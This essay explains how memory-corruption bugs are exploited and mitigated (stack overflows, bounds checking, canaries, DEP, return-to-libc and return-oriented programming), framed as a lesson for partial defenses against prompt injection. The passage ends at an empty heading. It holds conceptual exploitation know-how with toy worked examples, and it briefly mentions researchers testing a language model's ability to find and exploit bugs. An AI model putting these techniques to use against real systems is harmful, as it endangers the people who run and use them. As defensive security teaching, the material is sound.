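# Memory-Corruption Mitigations and What They Teach About Partial Defenses Against Prompt Injection

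## How memory corruption lets an attacker run code

Memory corruption is an error in which a program writes to memory it should not write to. It is mainly a problem in C and C++, languages that leave the programmer to make sure every memory access is valid. Attackers who can trigger such an error from outside, for instance by sending a program a message longer than it has room for, can often make the program run instructions of their choosing. Attackers have taken over computers this way since the 1980s. Billions of lines of C and C++ are in use, and Szekeres, Payer and colleagues judged it unrealistic to rewrite them all in safer languages in *SoK*, a 2013 survey of attacks and defenses. The software industry has therefore relied heavily on defenses that leave the bugs in place but make them harder to exploit. AI developers now also use partial defenses against prompt injection, in which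 a language model follows text in untrusted content as if it were an instruction from its user or developer.

### Memory, pointers and the stack

For a running program, memory is a long row of numbered cells. Each cell holds one byte, a number from 0 to 255, and the cell's own number is its address. A pointer is an address that the program stores so it can find a value later. Dereferencing a pointer means reading or writing the value at that address. In C, a pointer is only a number, so it doesn't record how large the object at that address is or whether the object still exists.

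The program's instructions are also bytes, stored in the same memory as its data. The processor keeps the address of the next instruction in a register called the instruction pointer. This address usually moves forward from one instruction to the next. A jump, function call or return replaces it with a different address, and the program continues from there.

A function is a piece of a program that other pieces can call to do a job, after which the caller resumes where it left off. Programs keep track of these calls on the stack, a region of memory in which the last item added is the first removed. *Smashing The Stack For Fun And Profit* (Aleph One, 1996) explains that each call adds a frame to the stack, containing the function's parameters, its local variables and the data needed to return to its caller. That data includes the return address, which is the address of the instruction where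 the caller should resume. When the function finishes, the processor takes the return address off the stack and loads it into the instruction pointer. The address that determines which instructions run next is therefore stored in writable memory, a few bytes away from ordinary data.

Programs also need objects that outlive the function that created them. These go on the heap, a region of memory from which the program requests blocks as needed. The program frees each block when it no longer needs it, and the memory manager can then reuse the same memory for a later request.

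### An overflow, worked through

A buffer is a contiguous block of memory that holds several items of one type, such as the letters of a name. Suppose a function reads a name from the network into an eight-byte buffer at addresses 100 to 107, and the function's return address occupies the next four bytes, 108 to 111. (Real frames usually have other items in between, which changes only the distances.) The function copies the input one byte at a time until the input ends, without checking whether it fits in the buffer.

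A five-letter name fits in the buffer. If the input is twelve bytes long, the first eight fill the buffer and the remaining four overwrite the return address. The function keeps running until it finishes, and then the processor loads the contents of addresses 108 to 111 into the instruction pointer.

If those four bytes are arbitrary, the program will probably crash, because they are likely to form an address that the program does not own. Aleph One demonstrated this by copying a long run of the letter A into a 16-byte buffer. Four of the As replaced the return address with one outside the program's memory, and the operating system stopped the program. An attacker can instead make the last four bytes form the number 100. The function then "returns" to address 100, the start of the buffer, and the processor treats the first eight bytes of the input as instructions. Eight bytes are too few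 to do much with, but real buffers can hold hundreds. Security researchers call this attack code injection. They call the injected instructions shellcode, because they classically start a shell, a program that accepts further commands.

The attack works because code and data share one memory, and nothing about a byte marks it as one or the other. The byte that stands for a letter in a name may also be a valid machine instruction. Processors of the period ran whatever was at the address in the instruction pointer. They also performed each operation in the attack (copying a byte, loading a return address, running the next instruction) constantly in normal use.

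### Spatial, temporal and logic errors

The overflow is a spatial error, meaning an access outside the bounds of an object. A spatial error can also reach distant memory without touching anything in between. This can happen when an attacker controls an array index and the program does not check it. The index is the position of the item to read or write. Spatial errors often come from faulty arithmetic, such as when a length grows too large for its variable and wraps around to a small number.

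A temporal error, usually called a use-after-free, is an access to an object after the program has freed it. The program makes this access through a dangling pointer, which still points to where the object used to be. This does harm once the memory manager has given that memory to a new object. Suppose the old object held the address of a function and the new one holds text from the attacker. If the program uses the dangling pointer to look up the function, it reads the attacker's text as an address and jumps there. The lookup only reads memory, and it reads from inside a valid object, so a bounds check alone would not catch the error.

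Memory safety means that every memory access stays inside a live object that the program is entitled to use. Spatial and temporal errors both violate it. The C and C++ standards leave the result of such an error undefined, so the program need not stop when one occurs.

A program with a logic error can use memory correctly and still do the wrong thing, because its code specifies the wrong behavior. In 1988 the mail program sendmail, which ran on many Unix machines, had a debugging option that let a remote sender supply commands in place of the recipient's address, and sendmail would run them. Even perfect memory safety would not have prevented this. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, traced the option to testers who wanted to check that mail was arriving at a site.

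### Six steps from a bug to a takeover

An exploit is an input, or a program that produces inputs, that turns a bug into an effect the attacker wants. Szekeres and colleagues divided memory-corruption exploits into six steps. The table shows the steps of an exploit that diverts a program's control flow, using the overflow above as the example, and lists the main defenses beside the steps they obstruct.

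| Step | What happens | In the example | Defense at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pointer becomes invalid, because it leaves the bounds of its object or because the object no longer exists | The copying moves past address 107 | Bounds checking; memory-safe languages |
| 2 | The program reads or writes through the invalid pointer | Bytes land in 108 to 111 | The same |
| 3 | The access alters something that matters | The return address changes | Read-only code; protection of stored code addresses |
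| 4 | The new value is the one the attacker needs | The attacker knows that the buffer starts at 100 | Address space layout randomization (ASLR), which makes addresses unpredictable |
| 5 | The program uses the altered value | The function returns | Control-flow integrity (CFI), which checks the destinations of jumps, calls and returns |
| 6 | The attacker's chosen instructions run | The processor runs the bytes from 100 onward | Data Execution Prevention (DEP), which bars the processor from running data as code |

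Steps 3 and 4 look like a single event in the example because the same four bytes overwrite the old return address and supply the new one. They are separate steps because an attacker needs a bug to change the return address, but also needs to know where things are in memory to change it to something useful. A defender can hide that information even if the bug remains.

The model branches from step 3 onward. An attacker may try to overwrite the program's instructions directly, but modern processors can make the memory that holds code read-only, which stops the attempt at step 3. (Browsers complicate this defense because they generate code while they run and need to write it to memory.) In a data-only attack, the attacker leaves the flow of control alone and changes a plain value, such as a variable that records whether the user is an administrator. This attack succeeds at step 5, when the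 program uses the value. In an information leak, the invalid access copies secret memory contents into the program's output.

The model also contains a loop. The attacker may alter a pointer at step 3, and when the program dereferences it, the attacker is back at step 2 with a new memory error and much more choice over which memory it affects. An overflow that reaches only adjacent memory can thus give access to distant parts of memory. Szekeres and colleagues concluded that an attacker might turn any type of memory error into an information leak. This matters a great deal for a defense like ASLR, which depends on a secret.

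A defense at either of the first two steps cuts off every branch, since every branch starts there. DEP, at step 6, stops only attacks that run injected code. It does not stop data-only attacks or attacks that divert control to instructions already in the program, of which return-oriented programming is the best-known method. Szekeres and colleagues argued that no policy can stop an attack that reuses existing code at that last step, because a program must be able to run its own valid code. On coverage alone, the early steps are the best place to defend. But the defenses most widely used by 2013 were at the later steps, largely because complete checking at the early ones slowed programs down or did not work with existing code.

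Most of these defenses are mitigations, which leave the underlying flaw in place but make exploiting it harder, rarer or less damaging. When a mitigation works, the user usually sees the program fail. Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2014) noted in a shorter version of the survey that a mechanism detecting an attack terminates the program, whereas a programmer who repairs the bug can handle the bad input and let the program recover. Replacing a takeover with a crash is a good trade for most software but a poor one for a service that must stay up.

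McCamant's *Day 7*, a set of university course slides on secure software, also groups the same defenses by where they are applied: during development, in the compiler (the tool that turns source code into machine instructions), in the operating system or in the processor. This grouping shows who has to act. An operating system vendor can switch on DEP for many programs at once, while changing the source code takes work from every programmer concerned.

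A sandbox restricts a program to a permitted list of files, devices and system services, and the operating system typically enforces it. It falls outside the six steps because it limits what an attacker gains from a successful exploit but does not hinder the exploit itself. Szekeres and colleagues left sandboxes out of their model for that reason. Limiting the attacker's gain is useful because the vulnerable program is seldom the final target. Cowan, Wagle and colleagues, in *Buffer Overflows*, described the overall goal as taking control of a privileged program and, if its privileges are high enough, using it to control the whole computer. An attacker who takes over a sandboxed program has few permissions and needs another flaw to reach the rest of the machine.

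### Early history

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described the problem to the United States Air Force. It examined whether people with different security clearances could safely share one computer, and listed ways a hostile user might break in. One operating system had a function that moved small amounts of data between the user's memory and the system's own. The function did not properly check the addresses it received, so a user could overwrite part of the system with new code and "seize control of the machine."

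The same report details an attack on a Honeywell time-sharing system. As a precaution, its operators had removed the means to write machine instructions, leaving ordinary users with BASIC and a reduced version of FORTRAN. FORTRAN checked array accesses against the bounds of the array, which ruled out an overrun, but the attackers noticed that one type of jump statement would accept any ordinary integer as its destination. They filled an array with numbers that were also machine instructions and jumped to it, which let them run their own code despite the bounds checks. Anderson called the essence of the break "transferring control into data." The code collected other users' names and passwords from a buffer that the operating system had not cleared.

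The first large demonstration came on 2 November 1988, when the Morris worm, a self-copying program named after its author, Robert Morris, spread across the Internet. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) gives a count of about 60,000 computers on the network at the time, and Spafford put the number of infected machines in the thousands. The worm got into machines by guessing passwords, abusing trust relationships between machines, and using the sendmail debugging option. It also used a stack overflow in the finger daemon, a background program that answered requests for information about a machine's users.

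The finger daemon read each request with gets, a standard C routine that copies input into a buffer but cannot check the buffer's size. While the worm was still spreading, Bukys (1988) warned other administrators in *THE VIRUS and the finger daemon (READ THIS!!!!)* that the buffer held 512 bytes. The worm sent more than that, and the excess overwrote the stack frame. When the function returned, the processor ran a small piece of code from the worm's message. This worked only on VAX computers with one version of Unix; the same bytes failed against Sun machines. Eichin and Rochlis also found that another daemon at their own institution, MIT, contained similar code with the same flaw. That code exited the program instead of returning from the function, so it never used the damaged return address. In the terms of the later model, the program was open to attack through step 4 but happened to be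 safe at step 5.

Programmers could have avoided the bug. Spafford observed that experienced C programmers knew gets and several similar routines were dangerous but kept using them, and that the forthcoming official C standard was about to include them. The remedy Bukys circulated was to replace gets with a related routine that takes a size limit, or to turn off the finger daemon. Spafford also recommended running each service under a separate user account so that an attacker who abused one would not gain the others' files, an idea that sandboxes take much further.

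Sixteen years after Anderson's report, the technique still surprised specialists. Appcanary's *A tale of two worms, three vulnerabilities, and one National Security Agency* reproduces a message in which the network engineer Paul Vixie wrote that he had long known about the hole in sendmail, but that the finger bug, which he called "One Very Neat Trick," had come as a big surprise.

The trick became common knowledge with an article by Elias Levy, writing as Aleph One, in the hacker magazine Phrack. The issue's index, Phrack's *Introduction* (1996), is dated 8 November 1996. Levy explained everything from the definition of a buffer to a working attack. Adam Shostack, a security engineer, later used the long delay before the article as his favorite example of the harm secrecy does. In Shostack + Friends Blog's *Buffer Overflows and History* (2008), he pointed out that the flaw had been in print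 since 1972, and said he believed that Levy's open discussion of it led to defenses in compilers and operating systems. He may be right, but Levy opened the article by reporting that people had been finding and exploiting many more overflows in the preceding months, and that alone would have given the makers of compilers and operating systems reason to act.

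## Bounds checking

A bounds check tests an array index just before a program reads or writes the item at that index. If the array holds n items, numbered from 0, the check requires that the index i satisfy 0 ≤ i < n. If it doesn't, the access does not happen, and the program usually stops. In the overflow above, n is 8. The first eight bytes of the input go into positions 0 to 7, and the check stops the program at the ninth, before anything reaches the return address. The lower bound matters too, because an index of −4 would reach address 96, in front of the buffer.

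The check acts at the first two steps of an exploit, so it blocks every later branch. It also doesn't depend on a secret, so an attacker who knows how the check works and where everything is in memory still can't write to position 8.

The program has to know n at each access to make the check, so many languages store each array's length along with its contents. Hoare's 1980 Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, describes an early example, an ALGOL 60 compiler that his team at the British computer maker Elliott Brothers delivered in 1963. Programs it compiled checked every array index against both bounds on every access. Many years later, the team asked its customers whether they wanted an option to turn off the checks so that their finished programs would run faster. The customers unanimously urged the team not to provide it, because they already knew how often index errors happened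 in live use. Hoare added that in 1980 language designers and users still had not learned this lesson.

### Why C pointers have no bounds

A C pointer is only an address, so programmers usually pass a buffer's length to a function as a separate argument. Nothing in ordinary C connects the two, so the compiler can't tell that the number is the buffer's length. C also lets a program point into the middle of an array, do arithmetic on pointers and convert pointers from one type to another. Nagarakatte, Zhao and colleagues (2009) argued in *SoftBound* that this combination of features makes it hard to add bounds checks to existing C code.

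SoftBound keeps two extra numbers for each pointer: the base, which is the address where the object begins, and the bound, which is the first address after its end. Before the program reads or writes s bytes at address p, SoftBound checks that base ≤ p and p + s ≤ bound. A buffer at addresses 100 to 107 has base 100 and bound 108. A one-byte write at 107 passes, but a four-byte write at 106 fails because 106 + 4 is 110. SoftBound runs this check when the program reads or writes through a pointer, not when it calculates one, because C programs often let a pointer run past the end of an array without using it, for example on the last pass of a loop.

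### Supplying the missing bounds

The most direct remedy is a fat pointer, which stores the base and bound together with the address. The research systems CCured and Cyclone used fat pointers. A fat pointer takes up more memory than a plain one, which changes the layout of any data structure that contains it. A program that uses fat pointers therefore can't share such structures with a library compiled for plain pointers. Programmers also had to change their source code to use CCured or Cyclone.

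Other researchers left pointers unchanged and kept a table of objects, so the program could look up which object an address belonged to. This works with old libraries, and one group applied it to the whole Linux kernel. But each lookup is slow because it has to find the range that contains the address.

SoftBound combines the two approaches by keeping bounds for each pointer in a separate table, indexed by the address where the pointer is stored. When the program loads a pointer from memory, it also loads the bounds from the table. When one function passes a pointer to another, the compiler adds the bounds as extra arguments. Since the layout of the program's data doesn't change, Nagarakatte and colleagues could apply SoftBound to about 272,000 lines of C without editing them. They also proved, for a simplified fragment of C, that the checks catch every spatial error. Szekeres and colleagues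 pointed out that complete protection requires instrumenting every module of the program. If an unprotected library changes a pointer, the table still holds the old bounds, and the next check may stop the program even though the memory access is valid.

A processor could carry and check the bounds itself. One such proposal, HardBound, inspired SoftBound, though Nagarakatte and colleagues doubted that the hardware would exist any time soon. The best-known later design is CHERI, a project of the University of Cambridge and SRI International. On a CHERI processor a pointer is a capability, which holds an address, its bounds and a set of permissions, such as whether the program may write through it. The processor checks each access against the capability. A program can narrow a capability's bounds but can't widen them. The processor also keeps a hidden one-bit tag for each capability in memory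 and clears it if the program overwrites the capability with ordinary data, so an attacker who overwrites a pointer this way can't use the result as a pointer. Arm released a prototype, Morello, in 2022. CHERI's drawback is that it requires new processors and recompiled software.

Apple's engineers designed -fbounds-safety, an extension of C for the Clang compiler, to work on existing machines. In a function that takes a pointer and a number N, the programmer can annotate the pointer with `__counted_by(N)` to state that it points to N valid items. According to LLVM, the open-source project that includes Clang, the compiler inserts a check wherever the program uses the pointer, and rejects code that lacks the information needed for the check. Slides in LLVM (2023) explain that annotations leave the memory layout unchanged, so a project can adopt them one file at a time, but that annotating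 every pointer is too much work. The compiler therefore requires annotations mainly where separately compiled pieces meet, and uses fat pointers for local variables, whose layout no other piece depends on.

In 2013 Szekeres and colleagues reported that most industry experts considered any defense that needed annotations impractical. According to the proposal for -fbounds-safety, quoted in Mill's *enforcing bounds safety in C* (2023), programmers had already adopted this annotation-based defense on millions of lines of production C in a consumer operating system. The experts seem to have been too pessimistic, at least about a company that controls both the compiler and much of the code.

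Bounds checking is easier to add in C++ because standard containers such as vector, an array that can grow, already keep track of their own length. The usual way of reading an item from a vector did not compare the index with that length. A hardened library adds the comparison, and the program needs no new table or larger pointers. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) describes how the company switched on the hardened version of libc++, LLVM's C++ standard library, first in the Chrome browser in 2022 and then by default in the server software behind Search, Gmail, YouTube and other products. The checks apply only within the library, so ordinary C-style pointers in the same program remain unchecked.

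### What the checks cost

Szekeres and colleagues collected overheads for several systems that use object tables, including a compiler patch by Jones and Kelly and two faster successors, CRED and Baggy Bounds Checking. The table lists these alongside the overheads that Google and Nagarakatte and colleagues reported for their own systems. The measurements come from different programs, so only the large differences mean much.

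| System | What it checks | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Kelly's patch | Pointer arithmetic, against a table of objects | 11 to 12 times |
| CRED | The same, for character arrays only | About 2 times |
| Baggy Bounds Checking | Pointer arithmetic, with objects padded to sizes that make the lookup quick | 60% |
| SoftBound | Every read and write through a pointer | 67% |
| SoftBound, store-only mode | Every write through a pointer | 22% |
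| Hardened libc++ at Google | Accesses through standard C++ containers | 0.30% |

Szekeres and colleagues found that defenses that slowed programs by more than roughly 10% tended not to come into wide use, and some people in the industry put the limit at 5%. A company that runs a program on thousands of machines has to pay for extra machines to make up for a 67% slowdown, while the attack it prevents may never come. Even SoftBound's store-only mode was over the 10% limit on average, and it leaves reads unchecked. Nagarakatte and colleagues defended this mode by arguing that nearly every attack needs at least one out-of-bounds write, and it did stop every attack in their test suite. But an out-of-bounds read can be enough to leak a password, or the addresses that an attacker needs to defeat ASLR.

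Google's 0.30% overhead is an average across its services, and the company said it was surprisingly low. One reason is that the compiler can often prove a check unnecessary and delete it. For example, if a loop counts from 0 to n − 1 and uses the counter to index a container of n elements, no index can be out of bounds. Engineers also removed a needless check in the library, which brought the overhead down from 0.35%. A small number of components remained opted out, and a handful of speed-critical pieces of code use unchecked accesses, which Google says it reviews carefully. The figure does not contradict SoftBound's 67%, because SoftBound checked every pointer in C programs, while hardened libc++ checks only its own containers. Google measured the overhead on its own code, and still described the computing resources needed at its scale as substantial.

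Expected overhead seems to have delayed bounds checking as much as actual overhead did. Slides in LLVM (2025) about Google's rollout describe the earlier assumption that bounds checking would add too much overhead for production. They also note that Microsoft's compiler had offered such checks long before, and that LLVM had already become better at handling them because other languages with bounds checking needed it. These improvements had removed some of the overhead by the time Google measured it.

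Google spent more than a year on the change. It turned the checks on in tests first, which exposed hundreds of bugs, then extended them to production over several months so that newly detected errors would not bring down a service. In total, the checks uncovered over 1,000 bugs, some more than a decade old, and Google estimated that they would prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 each year. Crashes from invalid memory accesses fell by 30% as engineers fixed the bugs. The checks also disrupted an exercise in which Google staff played the attackers, and would have stopped an earlier one. These results are good evidence that the checks find bugs and hinder attackers, but they do not measure how much real attacks on Google declined.

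By 2026 all three major C++ standard libraries had hardened modes, but these differed. Dargo (2026), in *C++26*, explains that the 2026 edition of the C++ standard defines a common version of these modes.

### Stack canaries and AddressSanitizer

Two other defenses are easy to confuse with bounds checks. A stack canary, or cookie, is a random value that the program places between a function's local buffers and its return address when the function starts. Just before the function returns, the program checks that the value has not changed. In the earlier example, a four-byte canary would occupy addresses 108 to 111, and the return address would move up to 112. An overflow that runs from the buffer to the return address would then overwrite the canary, and an attacker who doesn't know the random value can't write it back.

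By then the overflow has already happened, and the function may have used a corrupted variable. An attacker who controls an array index can also write straight to 112 and leave the canary intact. Szekeres and colleagues called such checks the weakest of the protections in wide use. In all six exploits they listed against widely used software, including Firefox and Internet Explorer, the attacker took control through a corrupted address used in a function call, so canaries were irrelevant. Compilers also leave canaries out of functions they classify as not needing them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a vulnerable function in the FreeBSD operating system that had no canary for this reason. The researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, were testing how well a language model finds and exploits bugs.

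AddressSanitizer is a testing tool that surrounds each object with a strip of forbidden memory and checks every access against a map of the memory the program may use. It also delays the reuse of freed memory, so it catches many temporal errors as well. The map shows whether memory is in use but not which object a pointer should stay inside, so the tool misses an access that jumps over the forbidden strip into another live object. Because it slows programs down and makes them use much more memory, developers normally ship programs without it.

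When AddressSanitizer reports an error, the error is almost always real. Carlini and colleagues used it to separate genuine bugs from the model's false reports, and all 112 bugs they sent to the makers of Firefox were genuine. But a test covers only the inputs someone tries. FFmpeg, a library for reading video, is among the most heavily tested programs in the world, and much of that testing involves feeding it millions of random files, yet it contained an out-of-bounds write for 16 years. The error occurred only if a single frame had more than 65,000 separately coded slices, and real video has a handful per frame. A check that stays on in production also covers inputs that only an attacker would think of.

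### Overflows inside an object, and freed objects

A bounds check can only enforce the bounds it has, and the right bounds are not always obvious. Nagarakatte and colleagues describe a bank account record that holds an eight-byte name followed by a balance. If a program copies a longer name into the record, the extra bytes overwrite the balance. Because the name and the whole record start at the same address, a table of objects can't distinguish a pointer to one from a pointer to the other. It gives both pointers the bounds of the record, so the check misses the overflow.

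SoftBound keeps bounds for each pointer, so when a pointer refers to one field of a record, SoftBound can limit it to that field. It does so only if the programmer asks, because some legitimate C programs use a pointer to one field to reach memory outside it, and the code doesn't show which memory the programmer meant the pointer to reach. A program might store the x, y and z coordinates of a point as three separate fields, take a pointer to x, and then step through all three as if they were an array. With narrow bounds, the check would stop the program at y. Narrow bounds can also break a widely used Linux idiom that starts from a field inside a record and works back to the record around it. Nagarakatte and colleagues saw no such false alarms in the programs they tested, but a defense that occasionally stops correct software is hard to switch on everywhere.

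A use-after-free also gets past the check, because the dangling pointer still has the base and bound of the freed object. Catching it requires knowing whether that object is still allocated. *Practical low-overhead enforcement of memory safety for C programs*, a dissertation on the same approach as SoftBound, adds a unique identifier to each pointer's metadata to track this. Memory tagging, a hardware feature, can also catch many such errors. In Google's analysis of memory-safety flaws that attackers exploited between July 2014 and December 2023, spatial errors made up 40% (the analysts could not classify 11%). Perfect bounds checking would therefore have left many of the exploited flaws in place.

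### The ipset bug

In C, programmers write many bounds checks by hand, and they can put a correct comparison in the wrong place. One example is a bug that came to light in November 2024 in ipset, a part of the Linux firewall that lets an administrator write one rule for a set of network addresses. For one type of set, the kernel stores one bit for each address between a first and a last. An administrator can request to add or remove a block of addresses by giving one address and the size of the block. The kernel rounds that address down to the start of its block.

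Suppose a set covered addresses 37 to 90, which took 54 bits, and a request named address 38 and a block size of ten. The kernel checked that 38 was between 37 and 90, then rounded it down to 30, so the block ran from 30 to 39. It checked again that the upper end was within the set, but it didn't recheck the lower end, which was now below 37. To find the right bit, it subtracted the first address in the set from the address it wanted, and 30 − 37 is −7. It stored the result in a 16-bit variable that can't hold negative numbers, so −7 became 65,529. The kernel then read and changed a bit far outside the 54 it had set aside.

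Park's small repair in *netfilter* added the missing comparison with the first address to the final check, after the rounding, and removed an earlier comparison that this made redundant. Carlini and colleagues described a 27-year-old OpenBSD bug with a similar omission. The code that handled network acknowledgements tested the end of a range but not its start. This was normally harmless, but combined with a second mistake it let a remote sender crash the machine.

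The ipset code tested both bounds, but it changed a number after testing it against the lower bound. A check that the compiler inserts right at the memory access would have compared 65,529 with 54 and stopped. The kernel's version of AddressSanitizer tests accesses at that same point, and it exposed the bug once an automated tester happened to send the right kind of request.

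## Data Execution Prevention and code reuse

Checking every memory access was too slow for most C programs, so operating system developers also tried to stop exploits at their last step, where the processor runs the attacker's bytes. With Data Execution Prevention (DEP), the operating system marks the memory that holds data, and the processor will not run anything stored there.

### Page permissions

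Operating systems manage memory in fixed-size blocks called pages, which are typically 4,096 bytes. Each page has an entry in a page table, which records where the page is in physical memory and has single bits that set what the program may do with it. *Part 3* of Microsoft's guide to Windows XP Service Pack 2 (Andersen and Abella, 2004) explains that DEP usually works by changing one of these bits to forbid running code from the page. If the program then tries to run code there, the processor raises an exception, which passes control to the operating system. Most programs can't handle this exception, so the operating system ends them. In the earlier overflow example, the exception occurs when the function returns to address 100, before any injected instruction runs.

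The DEP check adds very little overhead because the processor already needs the page's entry to find the page in physical memory, and it can test one more bit at the same time. Bounds checking in C had such high overhead because it had to track where each object begins and ends. DEP doesn't need this information, but without it DEP can't prevent the overflow itself.

Szekeres and colleagues distinguish two policies that rely on page permissions. Non-executable data means that the processor will not run the contents of data pages such as the stack and the heap. Code integrity means that the program can't write to the pages that hold its instructions. Together they make up W^X, short for "write xor execute", under which no page is both writable and executable. (A page may be neither, for example if it holds constants.)

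W^X has a weaker and a stricter version, because a program can ask the operating system to change a page's permissions at runtime. The weaker version only forbids a page from being writable and executable at the same time, so a program can write new code to a page, switch the page from writable to executable, and then run the code. The stricter version also forbids a page that was ever writable from becoming executable.

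### From Solar Designer's patch to Windows XP

isopenbsdsecu.re's *W^X*, a history of the defense, starts with a non-executable stack that Casper Dik made for the Solaris operating system in January 1997. On 12 April of that year, a programmer known as Solar Designer posted a similar patch for Linux. The x86 processors in ordinary PCs had no execute bit for pages at the time, but they could limit the range of addresses from which code could run. The patch lowered the limit so that the stack fell outside it. The heap remained executable. Solar Designer (1997), in *Linux kernel patch to remove stack exec permission*, warned that an attacker could still place code somewhere other than the stack, and that some programs might already contain suitable code. He claimed only that the patch would stop most overflow exploits.

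PaX, a project that developed security patches for Linux, extended the protection to the heap. It released its first version on 28 October 2000 (PaX Team, 2000, *announcing PaX*). This version worked around the missing execute bit by using the Pentium's separate caches of page-table entries for code and for data. The project designed a strict form of W^X the following month and released it in 2001.

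OpenBSD, a security-focused Unix system, introduced W^X in version 3.3 on 1 May 2003. According to *OpenBSD 3.3 released* (Miller, 2003), it covered only four processor families, all with hardware support for execute permissions. Version 3.4 improved protection on 32-bit x86 machines that November, though OpenBSD (2003) called the limit on code there a "best effort". OpenBSD adopted the weaker rule, which lets a writable page become executable later. PaX and Apple's iOS prevent this, and isopenbsdsecu.re criticizes OpenBSD for allowing it.

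Microsoft brought DEP to many more users with Windows XP Service Pack 2 in August 2004. By then AMD and Intel had added an execute bit to their processors. On machines without it, Windows offered "software-enforced DEP", which checked exception handlers but did not make data pages non-executable.

Even on newer processors, the default setting protected only Windows's own system programs and any others that opted in, probably in large part for compatibility. Andersen and Abella warned that DEP could break programs that generated code as they ran, and that some computers failed to start in the processor mode that the execute bit required. Windows also let programs request pages that were both writable and executable, so its DEP was not full W^X. Landi (2010) pointed out in *Is that PDF so scary?* that DEP can't protect a program that requests all its memory this way.

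### Return-to-libc

DEP stops the processor from running code that an attacker has written into data memory. It doesn't prevent takeovers altogether, because an attacker can also take over a program by reusing its existing code.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is false. An attacker needs the program to behave in a certain way, and the program's own instructions may be enough to produce that behavior. In *Return-Oriented Programming*, Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues describe the belief that keeping out malicious code also keeps out malicious computation as "flawed, but pervasive".

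Solar Designer never held this belief. In June 1997, two months after releasing his patch, he wrote that the best way around it was probably an attack called return-to-libc. Libc is the standard C library, which nearly every Unix program loads, and it contains functions for routine jobs such as opening files and starting other programs. The attacker replaces the return address with the address of one of these functions instead of the address of the buffer. On 32-bit x86 systems, functions usually read their arguments from the stack, so the same overflow can supply the arguments too. The processor then runs a legitimate function from an executable page, which DEP does not block.

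The attacker does need to know where the function is. Solar Designer argued in *Non-executable stack patch* (1997) that his patch was still useful because a remote attacker would have to know the exact version of libc on the target machine. If an attacker using a malicious web page guessed wrong, the visitor's browser would crash, and Solar Designer doubted that the visitor would keep coming back and give the attacker more guesses. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) makes such guessing much harder.

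An attacker can also call several functions in a row, because the processor takes another return address off the stack when each function ends, and the attacker may have chosen that one too. Still, many people thought return-to-libc was much weaker than code injection. *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) gives two reasons for this view. The first was that a chain of functions ran in a fixed order, so the attacker couldn't make it branch or loop. The second was that the attacker could use only the functions present, so the maintainers of libc might be able to remove the dangerous ones. One candidate was a function that runs a command supplied as text, which background services seldom used because it is hard to use safely on outside input. If both points had been right, DEP would have reduced what an attacker could do even though it left the bug in place.

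### Return-oriented programming

Shacham showed that both points were wrong. His attack, which he called return-oriented programming (ROP), uses short sequences of instructions that each end in a return. The sequences are often only two or three instructions long, and the attack does not call any functions.

The return instruction lets an attacker link these sequences together. The processor doesn't check that a function call put the return address on the stack, so an attacker who controls the stack can fill it with the addresses of the sequences, and each return will start the next one.

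Suppose a program's existing code contains three instruction sequences useful to an attacker. LOAD, at address 500, takes a number off the stack and puts it in a register, a small storage cell inside the processor. DOUBLE, at 620, doubles the number in the register. STORE, at 710, copies the number from the register to a fixed place in memory. The attacker uses an overflow to put four numbers on the stack, starting where the return address was.

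| Next item on the stack | What the processor does |
|---|---|
| 500 | The vulnerable function returns to LOAD |
| 21 | LOAD puts 21 in the register |
| 620 | LOAD returns to DOUBLE, which changes 21 to 42 |
| 710 | DOUBLE returns to STORE, which writes 42 to memory |

The program has now calculated 42 and stored it, although no programmer wrote a function to do that. The attacker supplied only a list of numbers on the stack. In effect, that list is a program, and each sequence is one of its instructions. This works even when the stack is non-executable, because the processor reads addresses from the stack but never runs its contents as instructions.

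Removing functions from libc does not remove these sequences. Some are the ends of ordinary functions, and others are there by accident. Instructions on x86 processors vary in length and have no markers between them, so the processor can start in the middle of one and read the same bytes as different instructions. Shacham compared x86 code to English printed without spaces. A reader who starts partway through "address" finds "dress", and "theaddress" contains "head". Long stretches of code contain many of these accidental sequences because so many combinations of bytes are valid x86 instructions.

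Shacham wrote a program that searched one version of the GNU C library for return instructions and worked backward from each to find valid instructions before it. The program found thousands of usable sequences, of which he needed only a few. He conjectured that any sufficiently large body of x86 code would contain enough sequences for the same attack. One library could not prove this. Shacham also acknowledged that fixed-length instructions, as on MIPS processors, would rule out accidental sequences. But Roemer and colleagues later built an equivalent set on SPARC, which also has fixed-length instructions, and other researchers extended the technique to ARM, PowerPC and several other architectures.

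### What "arbitrary computation" means

Shacham combined the sequences into gadgets, each of which does one complete job, such as adding two numbers, copying a value from memory or making a request to the operating system. He claimed that the gadgets were Turing-complete, meaning that, given enough memory and time, they could carry out any calculation that a computer program can.

The toy chain above falls short of this because it always performs the same three operations in the same order, and a general-purpose program also has to make decisions. An ordinary program does this with a conditional jump, which changes the instruction pointer depending on some value. In a return-oriented program, a gadget can get the same effect by changing the stack pointer, the register that records where the next stack item is. Moving it backward repeats part of the chain, making a loop, and moving it forward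 skips part. Return-oriented programs therefore don't have the fixed order that people had expected to limit return-to-libc.

A Turing-complete chain still runs inside the hijacked program and can do only what the operating system allows that program to do. Turing completeness also does not make gadgets easy to write. Shacham called building them a delicate and difficult task, although Roemer and colleagues later created a programming language for the purpose and a compiler that translated it into gadgets.

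Most attackers didn't need anything so elaborate. McDonald had already shown a shorter method in 1999, in which a few pieces of reused code call the operating system to make the attacker's data executable, and the injected code does the rest. Roemer and colleagues credited McDonald and other earlier researchers with the attacks that mattered on ordinary computers. They said arbitrary computation without injected code was of practical interest only where a program could not change its page permissions in this way, as on the iPhone and the Sequoia AVC Advantage, a voting machine.

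The difference between the two versions of W^X matters because, under the weaker version, a short piece of code reuse can be enough to make code injection possible again. The stricter version prevents this, so the attacker has to carry out the whole attack with existing code or find some other way to load new code.

Some researchers proposed defenses that detect these attacks by their unusual pattern of returns, but others bypassed these defenses with chains that used no return instructions. Control-flow integrity is a more general defense.

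### Just-in-time compilers

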